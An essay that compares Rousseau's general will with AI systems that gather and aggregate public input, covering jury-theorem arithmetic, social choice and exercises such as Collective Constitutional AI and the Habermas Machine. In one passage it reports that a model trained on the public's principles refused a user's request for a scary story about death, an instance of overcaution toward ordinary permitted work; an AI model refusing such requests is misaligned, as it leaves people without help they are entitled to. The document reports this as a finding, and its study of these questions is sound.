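# Rousseau's general will and AI systems that aggregate collective preferences

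## What Rousseau meant by the general will

The general will (in French, *volonté générale*) is the will of a people directed at its common interest and expressed in laws that apply to everyone. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the idea its best-known form in *The Social Contract* (1762). He distinguished it from the will of all, which is the sum of what individuals want for themselves.

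People who build or study AI borrow the distinction because their systems turn many people's views into one rule. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) describes how developers do this in training. They collect one-time judgments from individuals, such as which of two answers a person prefers, and then optimise a model toward the total, so that personal preferences become a rule for every later case. *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau* (Kim, 2024) goes further and considers using AI to realise the general will in lawmaking.

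### Obeying only oneself

In Book I, chapter 6, Rousseau starts with people who can no longer survive alone and so have to pool their strength. But each person's strength and liberty are also their main means of staying alive, so handing them over looks dangerous. Rousseau therefore wants a form of association that protects every member with the force of all, and in which each person, "while uniting himself with all, may still obey himself alone".

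Rousseau had already rejected two easier explanations of the duty to obey. He argued that strength cannot create such a duty. A robber with a pistol can take a traveller's purse, but a traveller who manages to keep it has done nothing wrong. He also argued that a people cannot sell itself to a king in return for peace, because prisoners in a dungeon have peace too, and that does not justify their condition.

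Rousseau's own answer sounds harsher at first, because it requires everyone to give up everything to the whole community. Since the terms are the same for all, nobody has a reason to make them burdensome, and each person gains the same right over others that he gives them over himself. This creates no master, since the people who gave themselves up now make the law. Rousseau calls them citizens when they share in making the law, subjects when they live under it, and the sovereign when they act together as lawmakers. A citizen who obeys the law obeys something he helped make, and for Rousseau "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves" is liberty.

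The solution depends on the law really being the citizens' own will. Rousseau concluded that the community may compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will. Such a person "will be forced to be free", a phrase that helped earn Rousseau a reputation as a forerunner of totalitarianism. Compulsion makes mistakes about the general will more serious, because someone who passes off a private wish as the general will can claim the right to coerce others.

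### Particular will, will of all, general will

A particular will is what one person or group wants for its own benefit. Rousseau thought that everyone has one, and that it can conflict with the general will the same person has as a citizen. His example is a man who treats what he owes the common cause as a voluntary gift, because he reasons that others would hardly miss it and making it would be a burden to him. A faction's will is also particular in relation to the state, though it may be general in relation to the faction's members.

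Rousseau distinguishes the will of all, which is the sum of particular wills, from the general will, which considers only the common interest. The two can differ even when everyone agrees. What makes a will general, he writes, is "less the number of voters than the common interest uniting them". His example of worthless unanimity is the Roman senate under the emperors, where fear and flattery turned votes into acclamation. During Otho's reign, the senators all cursed his rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that Vitellius would not know who had said what if he ever came to power. Even without fear, people may vote unanimously for a proposal only because it happens to suit each person's private interest, and a show of hands does not reveal whether they did.

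### Why a law must come from all and apply to all

Rousseau says the general will "must both come from all and apply to all". He gives the reason in Book II, chapter 6. If the people vote on what to do with one named man, the vote divides the community into that man and everybody else. Everybody else is not the whole people, so the vote expresses what one part of the community wants done to another part. When the whole people decides for the whole people, there is no such division.

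A law may therefore create privileges but cannot name the people who get them, and may set up a monarchy but cannot pick the king. When the Athenians voted honours to one man and penalties to another, they were, in Rousseau's terms, no longer acting as the sovereign but as magistrates, who apply laws to particular cases.

This generality also gives voters a selfish reason to be fair, because they have to live under whatever they impose on others. Rousseau writes that each citizen takes the word "each" to mean him, and thinks of himself as he votes for all. General wording is not enough to meet Rousseau's requirement, which is that an authentic act of the general will binds or favours all the citizens equally. A law can be worded generally and still describe a class of citizens so narrowly that only one family fits it.

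In an imaginary village, 100 households share a well that yields 10,000 litres a day. Each household wants 150 litres, so the will of all is the total of 15,000. The well cannot supply that much, even if the households vote unanimously to let everyone take what they want. Averaging their wishes still gives 150 litres per household. If 51 households act as a group and vote themselves 150 litres each, they use 7,650 litres and leave about 48 for each of the other 49. Their majority vote expresses a particular will. A rule of 100 litres per household uses exactly 10,000 litres, and each household can will it for everyone, including itself, even though it was nobody's first wish.

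Real politics is harder than this. Suppose the village has 500 people. A rule of 20 litres per person would also use exactly 10,000 litres and apply to everyone, but it would give a household of eight 160 litres and a household of two only 40. Arithmetic can't settle whether the village should divide the water by household or by person. Rousseau relied on a vote for that, in which citizens answer the rather unusual question of whether a proposal conforms to the general will.

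### The question that voters answer

In Book IV, chapter 2, Rousseau explains that citizens voting on a law in the assembly are giving an opinion on whether it conforms to the general will, not exactly on whether they approve of it. The vote count supplies the answer. The difference between approval and judgment matters to anyone who collects opinions, because a villager who reports wanting 150 litres can hardly be wrong about that, but one who judges that the per-person rule is best for the whole village can be. Rousseau's strangest claim depends on the possibility of this kind of error.

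Rousseau has to explain how people who lose a vote can be free under a law they opposed. He replies that they, too, will the general will, and have merely misjudged what it was. Defeat "proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". He adds that if my opinion had prevailed, I would have brought about the opposite of what I willed, and so would not have been free. Canon (2022), in *Three General Wills in Rousseau*, reports an objection to this last step from the philosopher Christopher Bertram, who argues that, by Rousseau's own rule, winning the vote would have shown that my opinion was the general will.

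Rousseau says the claim holds only while "all the qualities of the general will still reside in the majority", which depends on conditions such as informed citizens and the absence of factions. Once the majority loses those qualities, no one is free, whichever side they take.

Rousseau's voters are supposed to judge what is good for everyone, but some of the AI literature leaves this question out. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) locates the gap between the sum of individual wills and the general will in preference aggregation, the step that combines what people want into one result. That step does cause problems, but a better formula would still combine wants instead of judgments about the common good.

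### Does a vote find the general will or make it?

Bertram (2012), in *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will*, distinguishes two conceptions of the general will in *The Social Contract*. On the democratic conception, the general will is whatever the sovereign people decides when it legislates together. On the transcendent conception, it is a fact about the society, which legislation may or may not match. The text supports both. Rousseau calls laws "registers of our wills", and later in the same chapter he writes that the general will is always in the right while the judgment that guides it is not always enlightened. The second remark makes sense only if the people can be wrong about what the general will is. Bertram thinks the two conceptions may be reconcilable within Rousseau's own work, but that the tension between them remains and helps explain why later readers took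 his thought in such different directions.

Both conceptions have problems. If only correct procedure matters, a people can will anything, and the political philosopher Leo Strauss concluded that cannibalism would then be as just as its opposite. Canon answers that harm to any citizen falls outside the common good by definition. If a fact about the society matters instead, one would expect Rousseau to provide a way to check an assembly's decision against that fact, but he provides none.

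If the democratic conception is right, there is no general will for a machine to detect before the citizens vote. At most, it could correctly forecast the vote. If the transcendent conception is right, detection is at least possible, and a machine might in principle do better than an assembly. But its builders would need a way to check its answers that did not depend on what people had voted for or said they wanted, and it is hard to see what that would be.

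Canon thinks that "general will" covers three things: the implicit will a group has toward its members' good, even if nobody has stated it; the will an assembly declares by voting; and the personal general will, the part of each citizen's will that aims at the common good. Only the implicit will appears in Rousseau's *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), where just rulers can follow it without calling an assembly. By the time of *The Social Contract* (1762), he had dropped several passages in which someone could know the general will without the citizens' deliberation, and had added the words about obeying only oneself to his statement of the problem. Legitimacy now came from a declaration that citizens base on their personal general wills. A developer who hopes to infer the general will from a population is therefore closer to the *Discourse* than to *The Social Contract*.

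Canon uses the example of a turnpike to show how the general will could be read off from individual wishes. A community needs the road, and every citizen would like the others to pay for it. If the citizens vote separately on each person's wish to travel free, everybody else votes it down, provided that no coalitions form. The wish they share, to divide the cost fairly, survives. Canon takes this to explain Rousseau's obscure remark that the general will is what remains once the pluses and minuses among particular wills have cancelled out.

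This version of the general will looks like something a computer could work out. Canon considers it useless for real politics, because no citizen knows enough to deduce the implicit will and no decision procedure could reliably express it. Better data might weaken the objection about knowledge, but it would do less to answer another of Canon's points, that deliberation and voting also change how citizens see the common good. A system that infers the result from citizens' earlier views leaves out the deliberation and voting that would have changed some of their minds.

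*A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will* (Hatch 2024) defines a will as a capacity to decide what to do in accordance with some conception of the good. Hatch concludes that the general will needs both a conception of the common good and a way of deciding, such as a voting procedure, because neither is a will on its own. In Hatch's account, citizens must also share this capacity in a strict sense, meaning that they can exercise it only together. The justices of the US Supreme Court share their power to decide cases in this way, whereas two people who can whistle each have a separate ability.

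Much depends on when something *we* do is also something *I* do. Hatch imagines a couple who agree about their common good. One of them replaces the television without telling the other. The purchase may fit everything they agree on, and the other may approve of it afterwards, but they did not decide on it together. In another example, someone records a musician playing a few notes, without regard to how they fit together, and later adds other notes to make a melody. The musician did not play that melody, despite supplying some of its notes. To count as authors, participants have to use their own capacity to will, know what they are contributing to, and help shape the whole. Otherwise what they do is "mere input". Consultation is not enough if somebody else makes the final decision alone.

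Of these accounts, Hatch's is the least favorable to AI systems. A person whose opinions end up in a training set is in much the same position as the recorded musician. Dai reaches a similar view from computer science, arguing that people are more than "data generators" for the general will and that a decision gets its legitimacy from their renewed commitment to the result.

Hatch leaves room for a weaker claim. If I want the best diet, and the Mediterranean diet is the best, then in one sense I want the Mediterranean diet without knowing it. In that sense, a people already wills whatever laws would serve its common good. A machine might conceivably find such a law, but it would be only a good proposal until the people adopted it.

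The standard is severe for people and parliaments as well as software. The citizens Hatch describes regard their own will on legislative questions as unsettled until the votes are in, and Rousseau himself described making such citizens as changing human nature. He also denied that anyone can represent a people's will, so most existing parliaments would fail the standard too.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that the general will is something definite that can be found. They argue that experience of deep and lasting disagreement has displaced Rousseau's ideal, and that no collective will can be identified independently of some procedure for representing it. In the well example, this seems right about the choice between households and heads, but much less right about the 51 households that help themselves and leave the others 48 litres. The idea of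 a general will may be more useful for ruling out proposals than for choosing one.

### Four questions for an AI system

Whichever of these readings is correct, anyone who says that an AI system has found the general will, or may act on it, must answer four questions.

For Rousseau, a will that comes from only some of the people is particular in relation to the rest. A developer who relies on volunteers or paid raters therefore has to explain why their answers should count for everyone else.

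Rousseau wanted people to judge what is good for everyone. If people tell an AI system only what they would like, their answers provide material for what he called the will of all, the sum of private wills. To find the general will, the system would have to get judgments about the common good from somewhere else.

The method a system uses to combine people's answers can decide the outcome before anyone has given an opinion. In the village, averaging gives 150 litres that the well does not have, and a bare majority can leave nearly half the households short.

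Rousseau held that only the citizens could give a proposal the authority of law. A statement of the common interest was only a draft until they enacted it, even if it was accurate and its author was wise.

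## Can counting votes reveal the general will?

Canon's turnpike is one attempt to explain how private wishes could cancel out and leave the general will. Rousseau writes about private wishes cancelling out in Book II, chapter 3, of *The Social Contract*, "Whether the General Will Is Fallible", which Standard Ebooks publishes in English.

Rousseau gives no example, but the village with the well can serve as one. Suppose the villagers want to hold back some water each day in case of drought, and 1,000 litres would be best for everyone. Fifty households have gardens and lean towards holding back too little, so they each propose 800 litres. The other fifty worry about drought and each propose 1,200. The two leanings cancel, and the average is 1,000, which nobody proposed. If the gardeners meet beforehand and agree to propose 400, the average drops to 800.

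Cancelling only works on mistakes that point in opposite directions. When all 100 households wanted 150 litres each, there was nothing to cancel.

For a vote to reveal the general will, Rousseau says citizens must have adequate information and "no communication one with another" while they decide. There should also be no partial associations, his term for factions whose members vote together for the group's interest. Once factions form, he says, there are only as many votes as there are associations, and if one of them outweighs all the rest, there is no longer a general will. If a state can't avoid factions, it should have as many as possible and keep them roughly equal. Rousseau claims that informed citizens who did not communicate would always reach a good decision, but the chapter contains no proof of this strong claim.

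### The jury theorem

In 1988 the political scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld suggested a mathematical basis for Rousseau's confidence. They used a result that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785, about when a majority is more likely to be right than one voter. Grofman, Owen and Feld had set out its assumptions in earlier work: there are two options, one of them correct; every voter has the same probability *p* of picking it; the voters choose independently; and a simple majority decides. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

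P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* voters get the answer right. The formula adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half the voters are right. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 98% of the time.

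Factions destroy most of this gain. Suppose the 101 voters form three blocs, none with a majority, and everyone copies the leader of their bloc. Any two blocs can outvote the third, so the assembly is only as reliable as three people, at 64.8%. If one bloc has 51 members, its leader decides every vote and reliability falls to 60%. This fits Rousseau's complaint that factions leave only as many votes as there are associations, and his advice to have many small associations if there must be any.

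The theorem also helps explain a remark in Book IV, where Rousseau says that the general will is more dominant the closer opinion comes to unanimity. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and *p* is 0.6, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A result of 51 to 50 therefore leaves odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, the same as asking one person. A result of 61 to 40 gives odds of about 5,000 to 1, so publishing the winning answer without the margin leaves out most of the evidence.

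### Voters who make the same mistake

All of these figures depend on voters judging independently, which a secret ballot doesn't guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same way of framing a problem. These common causes make their errors coincide.

Suppose the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten, and each voter is right 65% of the time in those cases. In the tenth case the evidence is misleading and each voter is right only 15% of the time, so the average is still 60%. But a majority of 101 voters is now right about 90% of the time instead of 98%, and a million voters would do no better, because most of them would still be wrong in the tenth case. For reasons like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the conclusion that a huge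 electorate is infallible and favours the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. Rousseau's "always" is therefore too strong, even if the rest of Grofman and Feld's reading is right.

This matters for a proposal that Revel and Pénigaud mention, to simulate citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values. If one language model plays 101 citizens, they can't influence each other's votes unless the designer lets them. But they all come from the same training, so they would probably share errors much as a bloc does. In the worst case, they are all wrong on the same questions, and 101 of them are no more reliable than one. Giving them different biographies may help, but someone would have to measure how often they still make the same mistakes before claiming anything like the 98%.

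### The debate of 1989

The philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron each replied to Grofman and Feld's article. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) contains both replies and a response from Grofman and Feld. All four agreed that Rousseau's voters give opinions on a factual question, which is what the general will is. They disagreed about how much else in Rousseau the theorem explains.

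Waldron pointed out that the theorem also works in reverse, so that if voters are more often wrong than right, larger majorities are less reliable than smaller ones. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Condorcet thought that prejudice made people do worse than chance, and that very large assemblies would contain a great deal of it. It isn't clear that Rousseau thought voters did better than chance either. In Book II, chapter 6, he calls the people a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it. The theorem can't justify optimism about voters, since it only shows that majorities magnify whatever tendency voters already have.

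Waldron considered several ways to raise voters' competence. Condorcet wanted to ask an unenlightened people only those questions on which direct personal interest would guide them well, or else to let them elect better-informed representatives. Rousseau rejected representatives but had a wise lawgiver draft the laws, an idea Waldron found hard to take seriously as practical politics. Waldron himself hoped that debate would make voters more competent.

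That seems to break Rousseau's rule against communication. Estlund replied that Rousseau says only that the decision would always be good *if* the citizens did not communicate, which doesn't imply that they must not. He also cited a 1764 passage in which Rousseau describes citizens stating their views, with reasons, before they vote. Waldron reads "communication" in II.3 as probably meaning intrigue, since Rousseau's next sentence is about factions.

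Debate doesn't necessarily break the theorem's independence condition either. If I vote for the household rule because you are voting for it, we are close to being one voter. But Waldron says that if you convince me with an argument, you have changed my competence, and we can still vote independently afterwards. Grofman and Feld accepted that voters can discuss an issue and remain independent, though they saw only limited evidence that discussion makes groups more accurate. Copying a vote is certainly worse than being persuaded, but Waldron's distinction may be a little too generous. A bad argument that everyone hears is also a common cause of their votes, and it can mislead a whole assembly even if its members think for themselves.

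Estlund had a different worry about factions. If a faction settles its line by an honest internal vote, that line should be more reliable than a typical member, so perhaps factions could improve the final decision. Grofman and Feld worked this out for nine equally competent voters with *p* at 0.6:

| How the nine voters decide | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes separately | 73.3% |
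| Three groups of three hold internal votes, then vote as blocs | 71.6% |
| Five members hold an internal vote and impose the result | 68.3% |

Factions hurt in each case, but not by much. This supports Estlund's main point, that something besides the reduced number of votes must have bothered Rousseau. Members of a faction vote on what would be good for the faction, while everyone else votes on what would be good for the whole people, and it makes no sense to pool answers to two different questions. Grofman and Feld agreed that this was a serious danger.

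They also showed that equal votes aren't always best when voters differ in ability. Suppose three of the nine are right 90% of the time and the other six 60%. Simple majority rule then gives the right answer 91% of the time. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), raises this to 97%. The three experts get a weight of 2.20 each and the others 0.41. A computer could easily apply such weights, but it is hard to find out who deserves them, because there are no known correct answers about the common good to test people against.

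There may be no answer to check the vote against because the vote itself creates the answer. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) argues that, for Rousseau, the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not merely strong evidence of it. The jury theorem requires a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. If the vote creates the answer, the majority is right by definition, and asking how often it is right tells us nothing.

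This objection is decisive on what Bertram calls the democratic conception of the general will. It has less force on the transcendent conception, which gets some support from Rousseau's remark in II.3 that the people is often deceived about its own good. A defender of the objection could answer that only a majority under the right conditions makes the general will, and that a deceived people doesn't meet them. But then the general will depends mainly on those conditions, and the arithmetic explains very little of it.

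### When people report what they want

The jury theorem applies to judgments, which can be right or wrong, but many surveys collect preferences. There is also no one obvious way to count preferences, so a count may not show what a group wants overall.

Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. If only first choices count, *a* wins with four of the seven votes. But *b* wins under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Option *b* gets 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 points, and *a* gets 4 × 2 = 8.

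Both results are defensible. A majority prefers *a* to each of the other options, but three voters rank it last, while nobody ranks *b* last. None of the seven voters changed their ranking between the two counts or made a mistake. The winner depended on the choice of aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the rankings into one result.

Majority rule sometimes fails to produce a winner. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, imagines a country that can escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. The hawks most want to escalate, and would rather end the war than carry on. The doves want to end it, with carrying on as their second choice. The centrists want to carry on, and would rather escalate than end the war. Any two groups make up a majority, so one majority prefers escalating to ending the war, another prefers ending it to carrying on, and a third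 prefers carrying on to escalating. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, and it can occur even when every citizen's ranking is consistent.

In a cycle, the order of voting can decide the outcome. If the country first votes between escalating and ending the war, escalation wins and then loses to carrying on. If it first votes between ending the war and carrying on, ending it wins and then loses to escalation. Whichever option enters last will win, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order of the votes.

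### Riker and the replies to him

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority rule. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few conditions that look reasonable, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not making one person a dictator. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that if the result depends on the counting method and the agenda, voting doesn't reveal a will of the people. He used this argument against populism, by which he meant the view that the people's will, as voting reveals it, ought to be law. In a passage that Ingham quotes, Riker says that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

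Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that a cycle shows only that the vote failed to find the general will, not that there is none. *The General Will and Social Choice Theory* (1992) raises two problems with this reply. First, citizens may not notice when a cycle lies behind a result, and will then feel bound by an arbitrary decision. Second, if the general will depends in any way on individual judgments or preferences, the problem of combining them affects the general will itself as well as attempts to measure it.

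Estlund had made much the same point about interests. Even if we ignore votes and rank the options by how well they actually serve each citizen, we still have to combine those rankings, and Arrow's result applies to that step too. Estlund thought we might avoid the problem by denying that a common good must exist for every conceivable set of rankings. Perhaps some groups are so divided that they aren't a political community and have no general will. He admitted that this would need an account of which groups those are.

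Grofman and Feld tried to resolve this using the votes themselves. If people are all trying to judge the same thing, however badly, then the better one option is than another, the larger its majority should tend to be. Majorities that follow this pattern don't form a cycle, and Grofman and Feld were willing to take the Borda winner as a sign of the general will, provided that the voters were on average more likely to be right than wrong. For the seven voters, this reasoning slightly favours *b*. It beats *c* by six votes to one, whereas *a* beats *c* by only four to three, and *a*'s one-vote win over *b* could easily be an error. But this assumes that the seven were judging the common good. If they were only saying what they would like, *a*'s win over *b* isn't an error.

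The political theorist Gerry Mackie thought such replies were clever but not enough to refute Riker. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), he instead attacked Riker's factual premise, arguing that cycles rarely occur. Ingham finds this argument too hasty. Mackie relied partly on experiments in which groups voting by majority rule settled on a decision and stuck to it. A group can do that even when a majority would have preferred something else, so a stable decision doesn't show that the group's preferences were free of cycles.

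The likelihood of cycles depends a good deal on the question. If the villagers vote only on how many litres to hold back for a drought, and each prefers amounts closer to their own favourite, the middle villager's favourite beats every other amount. If they vote on how to divide the water between homes, gardens and animals, they have to trade off more than one quantity. Ingham reports that for questions like this, the same preference for options closer to one's favourite has the opposite effect, and there is almost never a division that no majority would want to replace.

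Ingham still thinks that cycles do little harm to Rousseau's direct democracy, because citizens who vote on the laws themselves control policy whether or not they have a collective will. This defends the assembly's votes as a means of control, not as evidence of a general will. The defense therefore doesn't apply when someone collects opinions from people who had no vote on the result.

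## What AI systems do with public input

Kim and Dai bring up Rousseau themselves, but the designers of two well-known systems for gathering people's views had other aims, and other people hold those systems to Rousseau's standard. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot on what a sample of the public wanted it to do. They say they tried to avoid strong claims that their participants represented "the will of the U.S. public". Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that looks for common ground and named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They describe Habermas as believing that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

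### Collective constitutional AI

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Its employees had written the list, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, tried getting the principles from members of the public instead.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't match by race. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had already heard of or used ChatGPT. That assumption seems too optimistic, because many people who have heard of ChatGPT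 never discuss it, and they would also have to live with a public chatbot's rules.

The participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The question on the page was "What rules should our AI follow?" This is closer to Rousseau's question than a survey of personal tastes, since a rule would apply to every user. But people weren't instructed to judge what would be good for everyone, and Huang and colleagues treat the votes as preferences. Someone who voted for convenience, which became one of the principles, may just have wanted a convenient chatbot.

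The researchers wrote 21 examples to show what a suitable statement looked like. Two of them raised Rousseau's problem directly. One would have the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the participants to get into the constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's 2023 post about the exercise, lists both among the conflicting "public statements", although the researchers had written them. The constitution does include a principle about encouraging "the common good between humans". That principle is easy to agree with because it leaves open what the AI should do when the common good conflicts with somebody's wishes.

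### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and proposals that this kind of training couldn't carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. The average participant cast 34 votes, enough to cover about an eighth of the remaining statements.

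The researchers chose among the 275 with a score called group-aware consensus. The Polis software first sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike. It found two, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. The score for a statement multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees with it:

GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The score requires more than majority support, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal paper from 2026, describes the whole process as "a kind of rule by the majority". If 90% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has about 83% support overall but scores only 0.63, below the 0.723 cut-off. A statement equally popular in both groups needed just over 85% in each. In the village with the well, the 51 households' plan to take 150 litres each would score zero if the software put the other 49 in their own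 group, because nobody in that group would agree. A minority scattered across both groups has much less protection.

The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took public statements in order of score until they had 95 as well, partly because they knew that training worked with a document of that length. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, they would have included more of the public's ideas.

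They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles beside Anthropic's own 58. After merging, an idea that many people had submitted counted no more than an idea from one person. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and wasn't sure it had made the right choice. The participants had voted on the original statements, not on the finished list. They were much like Hatch's musician, whose recorded notes someone else arranges into a melody.

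### What the public's principles changed

Anthropic trained two small models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's own. During training, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and those choices steer the model being trained. Because the training was otherwise the same, the researchers could attribute differences between the finished models to the principles.

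| Test | Model trained on the public's principles | Model trained on Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

Human raters compared the models' responses in pairs, and the Elo scores were calculated from their choices. A gap of 22 points means raters would pick the model with Anthropic's principles about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, and they describe the two models as equivalent in their abstract.

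The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test. The difference was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But its answers to opinion-survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like Americans' answers than the other model's were, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may well want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics, and a developer who inferred the public's rules for AI from political surveys would miss that.

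A short general principle can also apply to cases that voters probably weren't thinking about. One of the 75 principles favours the response that is "least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused to write it, while the other model wrote it.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) still described how closely models follow individual principles as an open question. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict. This is a large gap, because people who all want an AI to be honest, kind and law-abiding can still disagree about what it should do when it can't be all three.

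The public had no say in some other important decisions. Anthropic's staff, for example, reduced the weight of the harmlessness data in training because an early version answered the message "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous responses. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists many other points at which the public could take part, from whether to build a system at all to which data and training goals to use. The paper notes that a small number of people still make many of these choices centrally.

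### Later exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI

In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, which it took from this experiment. The company's new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors with writing it, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for feedback. Lawfare commented that the document seemed to invite public review, but that it was too early to know whether outside examiners would have "meaningful authority" to amend it.

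Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions a much larger consultation, in which the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, which is a good wish but a private one. A worker in Colombia, for example, was pleased to have cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people about particular responses instead of general rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt by their own preference, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The model and the people agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual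 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may slightly overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, sometimes using a model to draft them. Internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI says participants had judged each response in isolation, so someone might approve of erotica without considering children's safety. The reviewers therefore weighed wider dangers, such as whether a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation. In effect, the public supplied preferences and the company's staff judged the common good, rather like the just rulers in Rousseau's *Discourse on Political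 Economy* who follow the general will without calling an assembly. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

OpenAI's staff still made the final decisions about its Model Spec in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change and people from several departments approve the final text, with public feedback as one source of ideas. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, that could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

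### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine involving 5,734 people in the UK. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model generated the questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

Each member of a group first writes a short opinion in private. One language model uses the opinions to draft a set of group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. It can use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs and can name a winner even when the majorities form a cycle. The group wouldn't see that a cycle had occurred.

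The participants then rank the drafts that did best in the simulated election and write private critiques of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the group ranks. Each member then chooses between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. The process takes about 15 minutes for one question.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while the mediators took several minutes. Participants also approved more of the revised statements than of the first ones, and groups ended up less divided than they began. Tessler and colleagues got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but the statements revised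 after critiques tended to give minority views more weight than that.

Participants here had more control than the Americans who voted on Anthropic's principles, because they could read the draft, criticise it and vote on the revised version. The designers still chose the questions and the aggregation rule, and a different rule could have given minorities more weight from the beginning.

A voting-age law applies to everyone, so people asked about it may well judge the common good, as Rousseau's voters should. The machine can't separate such judgments from private wishes. It selects the draft with the best predicted rankings, whatever people's reasons. In the village, it might propose that everyone should have enough water and that the well should never run dry. All 100 households could endorse that statement and still not know whether to divide the water by household or by person.

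### Several statements instead of one

Sara Fish and colleagues developed a method in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) that keeps this kind of disagreement visible. Their system also uses a language model to write statements, but it returns several and matches each person with one of them. It is meant to give every sizeable group of like-minded people a statement that represents them. With 100 people and four statements, a group of 25 is large enough. The result falls short if 25 people would all support some other statement more strongly than any of them supports the one they were matched with.

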